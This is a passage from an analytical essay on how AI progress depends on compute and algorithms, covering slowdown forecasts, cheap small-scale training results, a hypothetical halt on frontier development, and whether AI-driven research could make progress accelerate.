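A freeze in spending might also slow progress in algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an earlier network that reads text one word at a time, they improved it 7.9-fold. The researchers raised the total to 76-fold by allowing for better data and other things they had not tested,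 but this is still far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and extending the trend to 2023 budgets gives a factor of about 350. They found only one other change whose advantage grows with scale, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could explain.

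A developer with a small computer got far less out of the decade's research than one with a large computer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, while ten years of Moore's law made hardware 32 times as good. They add that a researcher with a small budget may not even recognise a method that helps mainly at large scale, because in small runs it looks like a modest improvement or possibly a step backwards.

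The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers and GPT-3 was 6,000 times that size. Ho's team had looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible, although their data were noisy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another interpretation, that researchers found methods suited to large computers because their computers kept growing. With flat budgets, they might have looked for methods suited to small computers. If so, a world without deliberate investment would have different algorithms from ours, and we could not estimate their quality by running ours on a small computer.

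### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that computing limits the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Their forecasts concern METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete. The argument has four steps:

1. Task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
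2. Efficiency improves faster when developers have more computing for experiments, but new ideas may get harder to find.
3. When computing grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of that rate.
4. Task length therefore also grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. If computing grows half as fast, so does task length.

As a check, the analysis included two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, estimated task length rose with compute in nearly a straight line, flattening somewhat at the top.

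The paper then uses OpenAI's own 2025 spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. It projects that a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that one that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer.

These dates are already too late, because the forecast started from a seven-month doubling time for task lengths, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for newer models. The proportional rule still gives a rough estimate of the effect of freezing budgets. Computing would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 4.1, which is a quarter of the former rate on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time would stretch from 3.5 months to 14. Going from the 12-hour tasks of spring 2026 to month-long ones (about 167 working hours) takes 3.8 doublings.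 That would take 13 months at the recent pace and four and a half years under the freeze.

If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption that AI will not greatly speed up its own development affects the result much more.

### What small budgets have achieved

Repeating what a richer laboratory has already done gets cheap very quickly. OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019. Five years later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, matched it for $672, which means the cost halved about every ten months.

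The nanoGPT speedrun is cheaper still. Contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026. They use eight H100s, so the record run costs about 66 cents at $3.44 an hour per chip, and almost anyone can afford to try an idea.

However, most of those ideas came from outside the contest. Of the 31-fold improvement, techniques that contestants copied directly contributed a factor of 6.7, techniques they adapted contributed 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed only 1.6. Developers of very large models have adopted at least one of these inventions, Muon. Contestants began with an old design and spent much of their effort catching up. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2, which gives about a 1.6-fold improvement a year.

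Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a similar rate using a different method. They trained small models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 each year. Patel and Han suspect that the recipes helped large developers more, by preventing failures that would have made very large runs impossible.

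A small company called Magic has done much better than that. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with a fiftieth of the compute, for about $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a run that predicted text better than any base model the public can download. Magic estimates that the same result would have cost over $100 million with DeepSeek's methods. Money evidently matters less than the big laboratories' scaling curves imply, at least for predicting text. But this was still a deliberate investment, though a small one, because Magic wants to automate AI research.

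The newest evidence from a large laboratory is harder to interpret. OpenAI has published the loss of its models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast afterwards, by 0.156 a year. At the new rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous three years.

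This could mean that algorithms have started to improve faster than budgets grow. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used all the chips it had bought in the meantime. The sudden fall would then be a delayed result of earlier spending. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also mentions Toby Ord's suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The curve shows loss and dates but not the compute behind each model, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from algorithms and how much from spending.

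### If frontier development stopped

A halt to frontier development would come close to testing whether human-level AI can arise without deliberate investment. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a milder restriction, with safety standards that use loss as a shared measure. Developers would agree on limits, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

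Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Developers waiting at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods.

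A full halt would stop the large developers from training stronger models by any method. Suppose it holds and only scattered groups carry on, each able to spend about $4 million on a training run. Magic's run at about that cost used roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Suppose also, as a guess, that a human-level machine would take 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with the methods known on the day of the halt, about 60 times the estimate for Grok 4. The groups would then have to close a 30,000-fold gap in compute.

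| What continues after the halt | Years to close the gap | Extra years if the gap is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as before, algorithms gain 3 times a year | 7 | 1.6 |
| Chips as before, algorithms gain 1.6 times a year | 13 | 2.8 |
| Chips as before, no progress in algorithms | 30 | 6.6 |
| Chips improve half as fast, no progress in algorithms | 60 | 13 |

The top two rows suggest that scattered work would still produce human-level machine intelligence in about a decade. This assumes that small groups publish freely, that other customers keep paying for better chips, and that computing power is the only thing missing. The groups could save time by adding reasoning to models that people can already download, which DeepSeek's R1 showed to be cheap.

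In the bottom two rows, by contrast, scattered work would take a generation or two. In these scenarios, progress in algorithms came mostly from the growth of computers and stops when that growth stops, and AI companies were paying for much of the improvement in chips. If the value of a necessary method is visible only in a very large run, small groups may overlook it for decades. They would never find it only if chips stopped improving, or if governments kept lowering the permitted size of a run.

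Thirteen years is the most reasonable starting estimate because it assumes progress of 1.6 times a year, which is close to what small-scale work has achieved. It is probably too short, though, because the speedrun contestants took most of their methods from better-funded research, and a halt would end that source of new methods.

A halt also gets harder to enforce as it goes on. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $3 million after ten years of falling hardware prices, and about $28,000 if algorithms also became 1.6 times as efficient each year. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small firms, and eventually individuals, instead of a few companies. At that rate of algorithmic progress, a legal limit stated in FLOP would need to fall by more than a third every year to keep prohibiting the same model.

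### When AI does the research

Scattered groups would also have AI models to help them, which no earlier amateurs had. If this help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would rise from a factor of 1.6 to 1.6<sup>2</sup>, or about 2.6, and the 13 years would shrink to 8. The speedup might be smaller, since models still have trouble inventing training methods and the groups would have to split their computing power between running the models and testing the models' proposals.

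It is unclear how much AI has sped up research so far. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and thinks AI probably caused much of the change, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change a year later.

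The larger possibility is that progress starts to feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the condition with a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Each round of improvement then comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, even with no new hardware, but progress slows if *r* is below 1.

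Algorithms that need large computers make *r* look too high, because past gains came partly from growing budgets. Davidson thinks the error is small, since companies compare each model with a recent one. In his invented example, a company triples its compute between two models and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency, but the gain would have been 2.5-fold with compute held fixed. Correcting for this lowers the growth rate, and so *r*, by about a quarter. That correction would leave an estimate of 1.5 above the threshold, at 1.1, but would take an estimate of 1.2 below it, to 0.9.

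If *r* is above 1, the table greatly overstates the waiting time for any group with enough chips to run a team of AI researchers. The effect of a halt would then depend heavily on when it began. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that AI would take over a substantial part of AI research once models could complete tasks of tens of hours, and by spring 2026 models were close to doing so. After a halt in 2020, amateurs would have had nothing better than GPT-3 to help them, but after a halt now they would still have every model they had downloaded.
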